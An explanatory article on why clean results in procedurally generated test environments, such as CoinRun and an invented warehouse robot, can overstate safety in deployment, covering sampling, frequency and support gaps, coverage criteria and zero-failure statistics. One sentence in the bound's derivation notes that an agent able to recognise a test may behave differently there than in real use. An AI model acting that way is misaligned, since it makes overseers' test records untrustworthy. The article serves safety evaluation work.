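# When procedurally generated test environments overstate out-of-distribution safety

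## What a generated test environment is, and what passing shows

Procedural generation means using a program instead of a human designer to create content such as game levels, traffic scenes or simulated offices. Developers of AI systems use it to produce more training and test material than anyone could build by hand. In safety testing, a developer runs a system in several thousand generated situations, finds no run in which it did something dangerous, and concludes that it will behave safely in conditions it has never met. That conclusion can be sound, but it can also be badly wrong, because whoever wrote the program decided what could appear in the tests and how often.

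An agent is an AI system that receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. An environment is one specific situation in which the agent runs, and an episode is one run from start to end. For a hypothetical robot that carries bins from shelves to packing stations in a warehouse, each environment is a particular warehouse floor with its own lighting, load and people, and each delivery is one episode.

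A generator is a program that turns settings and a random seed into an environment. The seed is a number that starts the program's random-number routine, so the same seed and settings always produce the same environment. Changing the seed almost always produces a new one. For the warehouse, the settings might fix the number of workers, and the seed would determine where each of them stands.

A test environment also needs a check, called an oracle, to decide whether each run was safe. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys how hard it can be to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. The check is easy for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) discuss in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown and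 a run without one is a failure. The warehouse robot is harder to judge. A sensor can register contact with a person, but a robot that leaves a bin across a fire exit passes unless somebody wrote a check for fire exits. A clean record means that the oracle flagged no failures, though some may have gone undetected.

### CoinRun and its seeds

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built for research at OpenAI. A character starts at the far left of a level and must collect one coin at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms along the way can kill it. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the character takes it, dies, or has played for 1,000 time steps.

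CoinRun's generator makes each level from one of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) seeds. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. CoinRun later became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, though the generators do not strictly guarantee it.

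Researchers generate new levels to check that an agent's score doesn't just reflect memory. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding success, researchers had commonly tested agents on the same levels they trained on, so a high score could come from memory. In the CoinRun experiments, agents with the stronger of two network designs solved about 99% of their levels when they trained on 100, but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the two figures were nearly equal, at about 98%. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of Procgen levels. The agents looked competent over the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing. OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reported that agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels before they could cope with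 new ones at all.

Those agents are long obsolete, but the method spread. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) listed 55 environments suitable for testing how agents handle new situations, and 21 of them relied at least partly on seeds.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

In the CoinRun experiments, an "unseen" level is one whose seed was not used in training. Cobbe and colleagues state that training and test levels come from the same distribution. The platforms and enemies are in new places, but the same program placed them. Success on such levels shows that the agent has not merely memorised particular levels.

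A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is unseen in a much stronger sense, because no seed produces it. An agent could therefore learn to run right and ignore the coin, as some CoinRun agents did, without scoring lower on any generated level. The CoinRun paper also describes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, whose generator scatters several coins across the level at random, so a situation that is impossible under one generator can be routine under another.

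Kirk and colleagues separate the two cases formally by treating the seed as a "context" that stays fixed within an episode and asking whether the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. They say that training an agent on all but a few seeds and then testing it on those few measures generalisation only in a weak sense, by showing that the agent has not merely memorised the training seeds.

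"Out-of-distribution" means outside some particular distribution, but people often don't say which one. If a warehouse robot learned from recordings of one real building and its developer tests it on generated buildings, the tests are out-of-distribution relative to the training data but in-distribution relative to the generator, however strange the buildings look. A clean record on these tests is evidence about how the robot handles unfamiliar buildings of the kind the generator makes. Extending that conclusion to unfamiliar buildings in general requires a separate argument.

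### From a clean record to safe deployment

The inference from clean tests to safe deployment has three steps, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The sampling step extends the result from the environments the developer ran to all those the generator could have produced, weighted by how often it produces each one. Three thousand seeds are a tiny part of four billion, and Kirk and colleagues note that a random sample of seeds can only approximate performance on the full distribution. This is ordinary statistics, and it works well if the seeds are random and the oracle catches failures.

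The frequency step goes from how often the generator produces each situation to how often that situation occurs in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a small example to show that this step can go wrong even when nothing is missing from the tests. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both testers did competent work, but neither figure matches the 90.7% accuracy a German customer would see, because Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats.

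Designers usually choose a generator's frequencies for convenience. CoinRun samples its three difficulty levels equally, and Cobbe and colleagues liked the resulting mix because it formed a useful curriculum for learning. Procgen's generators are mostly equally likely to place an object at any valid position. These choices are sensible for a game, but a warehouse generator that makes every brightness equally likely will match the lighting of a real night shift only by luck.

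A generator's support is the set of environments it can produce, and the support step goes from situations inside that set to situations outside it. Designers exclude some environments for reasons that make sense in a particular game. In the Procgen game Miner, no object may start next to the player. In Jumper, obstacles may not appear side by side, since that could make a level impassable. The support can also lack combinations of values that each appear separately. Kirk and colleagues describe a physical simulation in which either friction varies while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies while friction stays at 1. Each takes values down to 0.5, but low friction and low gravity never occur together.

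Good results inside the support do not by themselves show anything about what lies outside it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give an example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Divide a square into quarters. Test cases come only from the upper left and lower right, real cases come only from the other two quarters, and the correct answer is "yes" in the upper half and "no" in the lower half. A rule that answers "yes" only in the upper half is always right. A rule that answers "yes" only in the left half is right on every test case, because every test case in the left half is also in the upper half and vice versa, but it is wrong on every real case. No number of test cases can distinguish the two rules. Similarly, if every generated worker stands upright, a robot that stops for people and a robot that stops only for upright shapes can have identical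 test records, but the second will not stop for a real worker who is kneeling to pick up a parcel.

### A bound on the deployment failure rate

The three steps fit into one inequality. Write g(e) for the frequency with which the generator produces environment e, and d(e) for its frequency in deployment. Write p(e) for the probability that the agent fails, in the sense of behaving unsafely, in an episode in e. The failure rate under the generator, G, and the failure rate in deployment, D, are then weighted averages of the same p(e):

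G = Σ g(e) × p(e)

D = Σ d(e) × p(e)

Now split the sum for D into environments inside the generator's support and environments outside it. Inside, g(e) is above zero, so each term can be multiplied and divided by it:

d(e) × p(e) = [d(e) / g(e)] × g(e) × p(e)

Let W be the largest value that the ratio d(e) / g(e) takes anywhere inside the support. Replacing every ratio by W can only make the sum larger, so the inside part of D is at most W × G. Outside the support the generated tests give no information about p(e), but a probability cannot exceed 1. The outside part is therefore at most the total frequency of those environments in deployment. Call that share u. Adding the two parts gives

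D ≤ W × G + u

The deployment failure rate is at most W times the failure rate under the generator, plus u, the share of deployment that lies outside the generator's support. If the deployment and generator distributions are identical, W is 1 and u is 0, so the bound equals the failure rate under the generator.

The inequality follows from a theorem that Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015) proved in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* about classifiers that are trained on one source of data and used on another. Their theorem covers weighted votes among many classifiers. With a single classifier, the term for disagreement among voters vanishes, and in the limiting case of their divergence measure, the largest frequency ratio remains. They too replace the unknown error outside the support with its worst possible value, because they see hardly any way to estimate it without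 extra assumptions.

The bound is pessimistic. Wiesbrock's first tester measured a 6% error rate with dogs as a tenth of the sample, while dogs make up about 43% of the German mix. W is therefore about 4.3, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 26%, while the true rate is 9.3%. A tester who knows the error rate for each animal should reweight the two rates instead, which gives the true figure. W is for the more common situation in safety testing, where failures are few and the tester doesn't know which inputs cause them.

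Nobody can lower W in general, though. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025)

 gives the reason in a theorem: the error rate on the new distribution stays within C times the old one for every possible predictor exactly when the frequency ratio never exceeds C. The intuition behind the result in *Compositionality in Time Series* is easy to check. Imagine a robot that fails only in the one kind of environment where the ratio is highest, and in everything outside the support. Its deployment failure rate equals W × G + u exactly. Anyone who wants a smaller number has to argue that the real robot is not like that, and the argument has to come from somewhere other than the count of clean runs.

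The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent fails with the same probability in a given environment whether the environment is a test or real, which an agent that can recognise a test may violate. The second is that the description of an environment includes everything that matters to safety. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, a simulated delivery and a real delivery are different environments, even with the same shelves and workers, and the real one belongs in u. In practice nobody can list frequencies for individual environments, so testers group them into classes, such as "dark aisle, two workers", and must assume that the generated and real members of a class are equally dangerous on average.

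More tests lower only the first term of the bound, W × G. A developer never observes G directly, but a run of clean tests gives an upper limit on it, and that limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests. More tests don't change W or u, which compare the two distributions. A million more seeds would still generate environments from the same support, so if 2% of real deliveries fall outside it, the bound never drops below 2%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a similar result from learning theory, in which no amount of labelled data from one distribution makes up for the lack of a sample from the other.

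Reducing even the first term can take a very large number of tests if their proportions stay the same. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 3,000 clean tests over five classes of event, which support a failure rate below about 0.001 with 95% confidence if real use matches the tests. One class received only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use, W is 51, and the limit rises to about 0.051 by the simple formula, or 0.040 by exact calculation. By the simple formula, the 3,000 tests then support the same limit as about 59 tests that match real use. Restoring the original limit would take 51 times as many tests in the old proportions. Adding 300 tests in the neglected class would come close, lowering the worst-case limit for a shift of that size in any class to about 0.0022.

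### Three methods from software testing

Software engineers have worked on related problems for decades, and three of their methods bear on the steps above.

Coverage adequacy sets a rule for when a set of tests is sufficient. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May) surveys such rules, and Pezzè and Young (2007) define one as a set of obligations that the tests must meet, for example that every statement in a program runs at least once. If the obligations come from a list of real warehouse conditions, coverage examines the support step, because a condition that no seed can produce is missing from the generator's support.

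Combinatorial interaction testing selects a small set of environments in which every pair of condition values, or every triple or larger group, appears together at least once. It is a check on the frequency step because it tests combinations that occur in the warehouse every night but that the generator rarely draws. Wiesbrock objects that such a set contains no information about real-world frequencies, so it cannot support a statistical claim on its own.

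Mutation analysis deliberately puts faults into copies of the system and counts how many of the faulty copies the tests detect. This checks the test record that the sampling step relies on. If a robot with its person-detector switched off also completes 3,000 clean deliveries, the intact robot's clean record is very weak evidence of safety.

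## Stating the safety claim and the conditions it covers

A testable safety claim specifies, before anyone runs a test, the unsafe event, its highest tolerated rate, the confidence that the evidence must provide, and the range of conditions to which the rate applies. The statement "the warehouse robot is safe" specifies none of these, so no test result can contradict it. If the robot bumps into a worker, its developer can answer that the bump was gentle, or that such bumps are rare.

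The safety claim for the invented robot is that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 delivery in 1,000 involves contact between a person and the robot or its load. The claim covers the conditions listed below, in the proportions the generator produces. The developer ran 3,000 generated environments, with one delivery in each, and the oracle recorded no contact.

### The parts of the claim

The oracle must be able to detect the unsafe event without a judgement call. Here any contact counts, even if a worker walks into a parked robot, so nobody has to decide whose fault it was. A developer could also choose a stricter event. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) require a vehicle that patrols a warehouse to keep a minimum distance from every moving object, including people. The distance must let the vehicle stop in time even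 if both are heading towards each other at top speed. A run in which a robot passes two centimetres from a worker's foot would satisfy the contact rule but fail the distance rule. The paper also requires the vehicle to slow down in doorways but gives no speed, so almost any slowing would satisfy that requirement.

The tolerated rate should depend on how much harm the event does. In a warehouse with 1,000 deliveries a day, the invented claim would allow almost one contact a day. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure in 100 million hours of operation. The robot's claim sets a far weaker limit because 3,000 clean runs can support it. Tests could still refute that limit. A robot with a contact rate of 1 in 1,000 would average about three contacts in 3,000 deliveries, and would have ten or more in only about one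 of every 900 such sets of tests.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the robot's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 3,000 random tests would all pass at most 5% of the time.

The range of conditions matters because the rate is an average over those conditions. Suppose the robot hits someone in one in ten deliveries on wet floors in the dark, and never in other conditions. If such deliveries are half a percent of the mix, the robot meets the claim comfortably. Proma and colleagues' distance requirement applies in all of the vehicle's operating conditions. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs separate evidence for each condition.

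### Factors and levels

"Normal warehouse operation" is too vague to test. Testers make it explicit by listing the conditions that vary, called factors, and the levels each can take. The robot's developer has chosen ten factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | bright | normal | dim | dark |
| Floor | dry | dusty | damp | wet |
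| Aisle width | over 3.5 m | 3–3.5 m | 2.5–3 m | 2–2.5 m |
| Speed limit in the aisle | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Load | none | up to 10 kg | 10–20 kg | 20–30 kg |
| Workers near the route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| Nearest worker's movement | standing still | walking along the aisle | walking across it | stepping out from behind a shelf |
| Nearest worker's clothing | high-visibility vest | light | dark | patterned |
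| Other vehicles | none | another robot | pallet truck | forklift |
| Camera lens | clean | dusty | scratched | partly covered |

These make 4^10, or 1,048,576, full combinations, and the 3,000 environments can include at most 0.29% of them. No factor describes posture, so the developer could test every combination without generating a kneeling worker.

Proma and colleagues took their factors from an operational domain model, a description of where, when and in what conditions a vehicle should work. The model branches from broad headings, such as static and moving objects, down to specific features, and the features at the ends of the branches become factors. Domain and safety experts decide how detailed the model should be.

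Accident research is another source. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from a study that recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. Annotators mark which types appear in driving clips of about ten seconds, and their labels show which dangerous interactions are scarce in a developer's data. Such a list can include dangers that a designer would not have thought of, but because it comes from human drivers, it may miss situations that cause trouble for a machine and rarely for people.

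A test set can also include a level that doesn't test anything. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a car joining a main road while another car approaches the same point at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of that point, the cars can collide only when their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. At any other spacing, a car that ignores traffic will pass. Li and colleagues therefore want every test to be one the car would fail if it kept its speed.

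The warehouse developer left out a "no workers" level for a similar reason, because an empty aisle cannot produce a contact. But the generator places workers at random near the route, so some of the 3,000 runs would have ended without contact even if the robot had ignored people.

### Bins and impossible combinations

Brightness and aisle width are continuous, so the developer has to divide them into bins. Binning reduces testing only if results at a few values in a bin hold for the rest. Li and colleagues give a condition under which this works for speed. Suppose that raising a car's starting speed never lowers its speed after braking over a given distance. Then a car that stops safely from the top speed in a bin will also stop safely from every lower speed.

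Crossing in front of oncoming traffic is more complicated because a slow start makes it harder to clear the junction in time, while a fast start makes it harder to stop behind the next car. If acceleration is equally regular, testers can take the gap to the oncoming car from the slow end of the bin and the stopping room from the fast end, and those two values cover every speed in between.

Real driving software often brakes inconsistently, as Li and colleagues found in seven of the eight open-source autopilots (programs that drive a car) they checked. Two of the seven, Apollo and Autoware, needed 26.0 and 22.1 metres more to stop, respectively, when they started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when they had already slowed to that speed from 30. A tester who records only the speed of these autopilots will therefore treat two different conditions as one.

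No physical law guarantees that a learned vision system does worse as the lighting gets darker. The developer can at least set bin edges where something is known to change, such as the brightness at which the camera switches to a longer exposure. Drawing a new value from within the bin for each environment, instead of always using the midpoint, also gives the tests some chance of revealing a failure that occurs in only part of the bin.

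The developer should write rules to exclude combinations that cannot occur. If a site's forklifts were too wide for its narrowest aisles, one rule excluding that pair of levels would remove 4^8, or 65,536, full combinations. The invented warehouse has no such rule, so all 1,048,576 are valid. Each rule needs a stated reason because it excludes combinations from the safety claim. "A forklift does not fit" is a good reason, but "Staff may not walk in the aisles after ten" is a poor one because people break rules like this, and a robot may meet them when they do.

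### When a set of tests is adequate

Once the conditions are listed, the developer needs a rule for when to stop testing. Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as a function C of a program p, its specification s and a set of tests t. In its simplest form, C(p, s, t) is either true or false, and testing can stop when it is true. In a second form, it is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how adequate the tests are. Choosing a threshold r turns the second form into the first, with the tests counted as adequate when C(p, s, t) ≥ r.

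One possible criterion for the robot is that every level of every factor appears in at least one environment. The measurement is then the share of the 40 levels that appear. Four environments can reach 100% if the first uses level 1 of every factor, the second uses level 2, and so on. Stricter criteria count pairs or larger groups of levels, as in t-way coverage.

Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for something much stronger. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), they proved that suitable tests can show a program to be free of errors. The theorem depends on two properties of the criterion:

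- **Reliability:** if the program passes one set of tests that meets the criterion, it passes every such set.
- **Validity:** if the program has an error, at least one set of tests that meets the criterion can reveal it.

Suppose a criterion is reliable and valid, and the program passes one adequate test set. Because the criterion is reliable, the program passes every adequate set. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one of those sets, because the criterion is valid. The program therefore has no error.

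Zhu and colleagues recount that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. In 1980 Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out that, for any particular program, every criterion has at least one of these properties. If some adequate test sets pass and others fail, the criterion is unreliable, but it is valid because the failing sets reveal the error. If no adequate set can reveal the error, the criterion is reliable because every set passes, but it is useless for finding that error.

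The robot that fails only on wet floors in the dark illustrates the first case. "Wet" and "dark" are both level 4, so the four environments described above include them together and may expose the fault. A different set of four could pair "wet" with "bright" and "dark" with "dry", which would also reach 100% but miss the fault.

Tests can also meet a criterion without finding any faults because, as Zhu and colleagues note, measuring adequacy does not involve checking whether the program's outputs were correct. The robot's coverage figure would be the same if its contact sensor were unplugged. They also say that the relationship between meeting a criterion and software reliability remains unclear.

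### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Engineers usually judge tests of ordinary software by how much of the program the tests run. Programmers write separate instructions for separate cases, so if no test runs the lines for "person ahead", the tests have missed that case.

A learned policy, the part of an agent that turns observations into actions, usually has no such lines. It is a neural network, which combines its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Its code does much the same arithmetic for every input, and its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all the code of every network in its experiments.

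*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, defined as the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons, so more tests could at least raise the new measure. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the method searches for errors by altering an input until several networks that do the same task disagree, while also trying to activate more neurons. The disagreement acts as the oracle, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand.

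Other researchers soon refined the measure. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one version that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called surprise adequacy, measures how much a test input differs from the training data.

Evidence against neuron coverage accumulated quickly. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on these methods, along with studies testing whether they work. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and error rates on natural inputs. High-coverage tests did find errors, but mainly because their makers had altered the inputs in ways that tend to fool networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)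 repeated earlier experiments and confirmed that retraining a network on data with increasing coverage does not steadily improve its quality. Methods that searched directly for errors also found more than methods that pursued coverage. *D-Score* (2023) summarizes earlier evaluations in which higher neuron coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

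Some results are more favourable to coverage. Guo and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues (2024) found that neuron coverage rose with the number of object classes in a test set, especially when there were few classes. Neuron coverage therefore measures variety to some extent, even if it doesn't predict errors. In the same experiments, coverage based on surprise did increase with the share of error-causing inputs. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that surprise indicated natural errors better than neuron activity did. Shi and colleagues found that higher coverage went with lower rewards in agents trained by reinforcement learning, so coverage could help identify episodes that go badly.

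These results support using coverage to decide which inputs to examine first, but they are a much weaker basis for deciding when to stop testing. Zhou and colleagues (2025), also cited in the survey by Guo and colleagues, found that where coverage did correlate with errors, the correlation varied with the size of the test set, the data and the kind of check.

The research also lags behind the systems now in use. The most common network in the papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed was LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, which appeared in 50 studies. They call for new measures tied to a test's purpose, and they warn that tracking billions of internal values in large models takes a lot of computing resources. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes neuron coverage on transformers, the networks behind today's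 language models, as largely unexplored. Sifakis argues that no current criterion shows how much of an AI system's relevant behaviour the tests have explored, and that exercising neurons is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety.

### A grid of situations

The alternative is to count situations in the world. For their warehouse vehicle, Proma and colleagues used four yes-or-no factors: whether the vehicle must pass through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its way, whether a person is present, and whether another vehicle is present. These give 16 (2^4) situations, few enough to test each one many times.

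They then used test data to estimate how often each situation leads to another, or to a failure. In their worked example, the chance of failing at the next step is 1% when nothing is nearby, 7% when only a person is present and 7.6% when only another vehicle is. A program can use such figures to calculate the chance that a patrol eventually ends in failure. The developer can also see which situations contribute most, which a single pass-or-fail record for the whole warehouse would not show.

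The grid is small because its cells are coarse. "Person present" covers both someone standing by the far wall and someone stepping out in front of the vehicle, so a clean record in that cell could come entirely from people standing by the wall. Proma and colleagues also drop any situation that did not come up in testing, and acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous ones. This also makes the grid always look complete, because every remaining cell has been tested. The developer should keep the untested cells and report them.

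### Hard scenes and easier ones

With over a million combinations, engineers may want to test only the hardest. This is enough only if success carries over from harder cases to easier ones, so that a robot that copes with four workers, a wet floor and poor light also copes with one worker on a dry floor in good light. Engineers make this assumption about many machines, and Sifakis gives the example of testing a computer system under its maximum load.

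Li and colleagues tested that assumption on the eight autopilots, using simulated merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. To avoid relying on opinion, they defined one scene as easier than another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the harder scene is also safe in the easier one. Moving an oncoming car further away, for example, makes a scene easier. An autopilot that has passed the harder scene has therefore performed a manoeuvre that would work in the easier one. If it fails the easier scene, it must have performed a different manoeuvre there.

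All four autopilots that used learned networks to drive from sensor data failed some scenes that were easier than ones they had passed. Each did so in one or two types of scene, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. Of the four autopilots built from separate modules, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. Small irrelevant changes could also alter what an autopilot did. LMDrive, one of the learned autopilots, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction, but when the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, it waited for both to pass.

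The tests used open-source autopilots in simulation, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule, and these tests found several. Li and colleagues conclude that testing only critical scenes is completely ineffective for some autopilots, which overstates the case against hard scenes themselves. The autopilots also failed near the point where going first only just becomes safe. In five of the six cases where an autopilot failed both near that point and in easier scenes of the same type, the failures near that point were more common.

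Hard scenes are therefore a good place to look for failures, but a pass in one is weak evidence of safety in the easier scenes around it. The robot's developer cannot count clean runs in a dark, wet aisle with four workers as evidence that the robot is safe in a bright, dry aisle with one. The easy aisle needs its own tests, particularly if most real deliveries happen there.

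## How many environments to run when failures are rare

The warehouse robot's developer ran 3,000 environments, saw no contact, and claimed a contact rate below 1 in 1,000. Supporting that claim takes almost exactly 3,000 runs without contact. Demonstrating much lower rates takes so many runs that researchers have looked for ways to steer tests towards environments where an agent is likely to fail.

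### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in an environment drawn at random from the generator. The probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.001, the chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, and if p were higher, the chance would be lower. So 3,000 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.001.

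For other numbers of runs, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. To plan a test, solve for n instead. With confidence c,

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 2,995 runs for a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and 4,603 at 99%. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula to decide how many times to repeat an action in a video game to see all its possible outcomes. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 10%, 22 repetitions are enough for 90% confidence.

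The result is only an upper limit on the failure rate. A robot that fails once in 10,000 deliveries would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time, so passing them all hardly distinguishes it from a robot that never fails. A single contact in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.0016, and a plan that allows one contact needs about 4,740 runs to support a limit of 0.001.

Lower limits require many more runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. By the formula, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the car was worth deploying.

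These limits apply to G, the failure rate under the generator's distribution. The developer still needs the earlier bound with W and u to draw any conclusions about a real warehouse.

### Records that look longer than they are

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the developer generated 300 floors and made ten copies of each, with slightly different shelf colours. If colour never affects the robot, it will either pass on all ten copies of a floor or fail on all ten. The 3,000 runs then contain only 300 independent results, which support a limit of about 0.01. Repeating a run in the same environment has a similar drawback, because it gives information only about that environment. Floors that repeat by chance among independent draws are not a problem, because they reflect how often the generator makes that kind of floor.

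Stopping when the result looks good also invalidates the bound. If a developer blames each contact on a glitch and restarts the count, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually reach 3,000 clean runs in a row, after about 19,000 runs on average. A milder version is to plan 3,000 runs, extend the test to about 4,740 if there is one contact, and extend it to about 6,300 if there are two. Each of those tests would pass such a robot 5% of the time if planned on its own, but using them one after another raises the chance to about 9%. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

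The same seeds also lose their value if the developer keeps using them while improving the robot. Suppose 20 candidate versions each fail in 1 in 1,000 environments, independently of one another. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does so is 64%. If the developer picks that version and quotes the bound, it no longer has 95% confidence. Testing the chosen version once on 3,000 new seeds restores that confidence. If the developer instead gives all 20 versions the final test, each needs 5,989 runs without a failure to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%.

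Repairing an agent makes the problem worse because the repairs target the environments in the test set. Uesato and colleagues replayed the situations in which their agents had failed during training. One agent got through every replay but still failed in other situations.

Clean runs by an earlier version of the agent do not count towards the total either. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the finished agent on 5,162 road layouts from a simulated car's training log. The outcome changed on 518 layouts, including 291 that the earlier agent had passed and the finished one failed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same agent can pass a layout once and fail it the next time, but a developer who had counted the old passes would have missed them all.

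### What agents learn from a fixed set of levels

In early experiments, Cobbe and colleagues measured how misleading a familiar set of game levels can be. They trained separate agents on sets of different sizes, then averaged each agent's results over 10,000 episodes. They used CoinRun and randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the nearby squares. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved.

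| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | not run | not run | 99.1 | 99.1 |

The gap had almost closed at 16,000 levels in CoinRun, but in the mazes it was still nearly 12 points. The number of levels that is enough for one generator is therefore weak evidence of how many another needs.

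These scores don't separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did so in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their agents moved through a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe. The researchers trained agents on up to 1,000 grids, until the agents stopped improving, and then tested them on new grids from the same generator. Even after training on 1,000 grids, the standard agent walked into lava on some of the new ones.

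Two simple changes reduced the number of catastrophes: averaging the outputs of nine separately trained networks, and adding a classifier that blocked any move it predicted would end in lava. With more than 100 training grids, however, the classifier also stopped the agent from reaching some goals.

The averaging did not help much in a simplified CoinRun, where Kenton and colleagues trained agents on 10 to 200 levels. An agent may jump about five steps before landing in the lava and cannot change course in mid-air. Their research group, OATML, suspects that averaging also made behaviour less consistent between steps. The uncertainty among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead after training on only 10 levels. It was less useful for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels.

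### A separate rate for every condition

The zero-failure bound applies only to the average failure rate over the generator's mix of environments. A developer who wants a separate figure for each combination of factor levels has to test every combination enough times.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the number of runs per cell:

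n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of environments to run is n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the largest error the tester will accept in the measured success rate and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the result is 738 runs per cell. The warehouse developer could manage the 2,952 runs this would take for the four levels of lighting alone, but covering all 1,048,576 combinations of the ten factors would take 774 million.

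Even 774 million runs would not guarantee that the measured rate is accurate in every cell at once, which is the guarantee Arab and colleagues attach to the formula. A 5% risk of error in each of roughly a million cells allows for errors in about 52,000 of them. To cover all m cells together, the tester has to replace δ with δ/m, which raises the requirement to 3,511 runs per cell, or 3.7 billion in total. In their case study, Arab and colleagues ran one simulation for each of 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision.

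The formula also requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for a success rate anywhere between 0 and 1. By the zero-failure bound, 59 runs without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 5% in a cell. But covering the whole warehouse this way would still take 62 million runs, and a robot that hits someone in one delivery out of 25 could meet the 5% limit. Testers can only estimate separate rates for a small number of broad cells.

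### Kinds of failure not yet seen

If some runs fail, the developer can estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose an early version of the robot made contact with people in 14 of 3,000 random runs, and the developer sorts these contacts by cause. Six involved workers who stepped out from behind a shelf, three happened while the robot was reversing, two happened beside a pallet truck, and three had causes that each appeared only once.

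The Good-Turing method (Good, 1953) estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of contact by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. Here the estimate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

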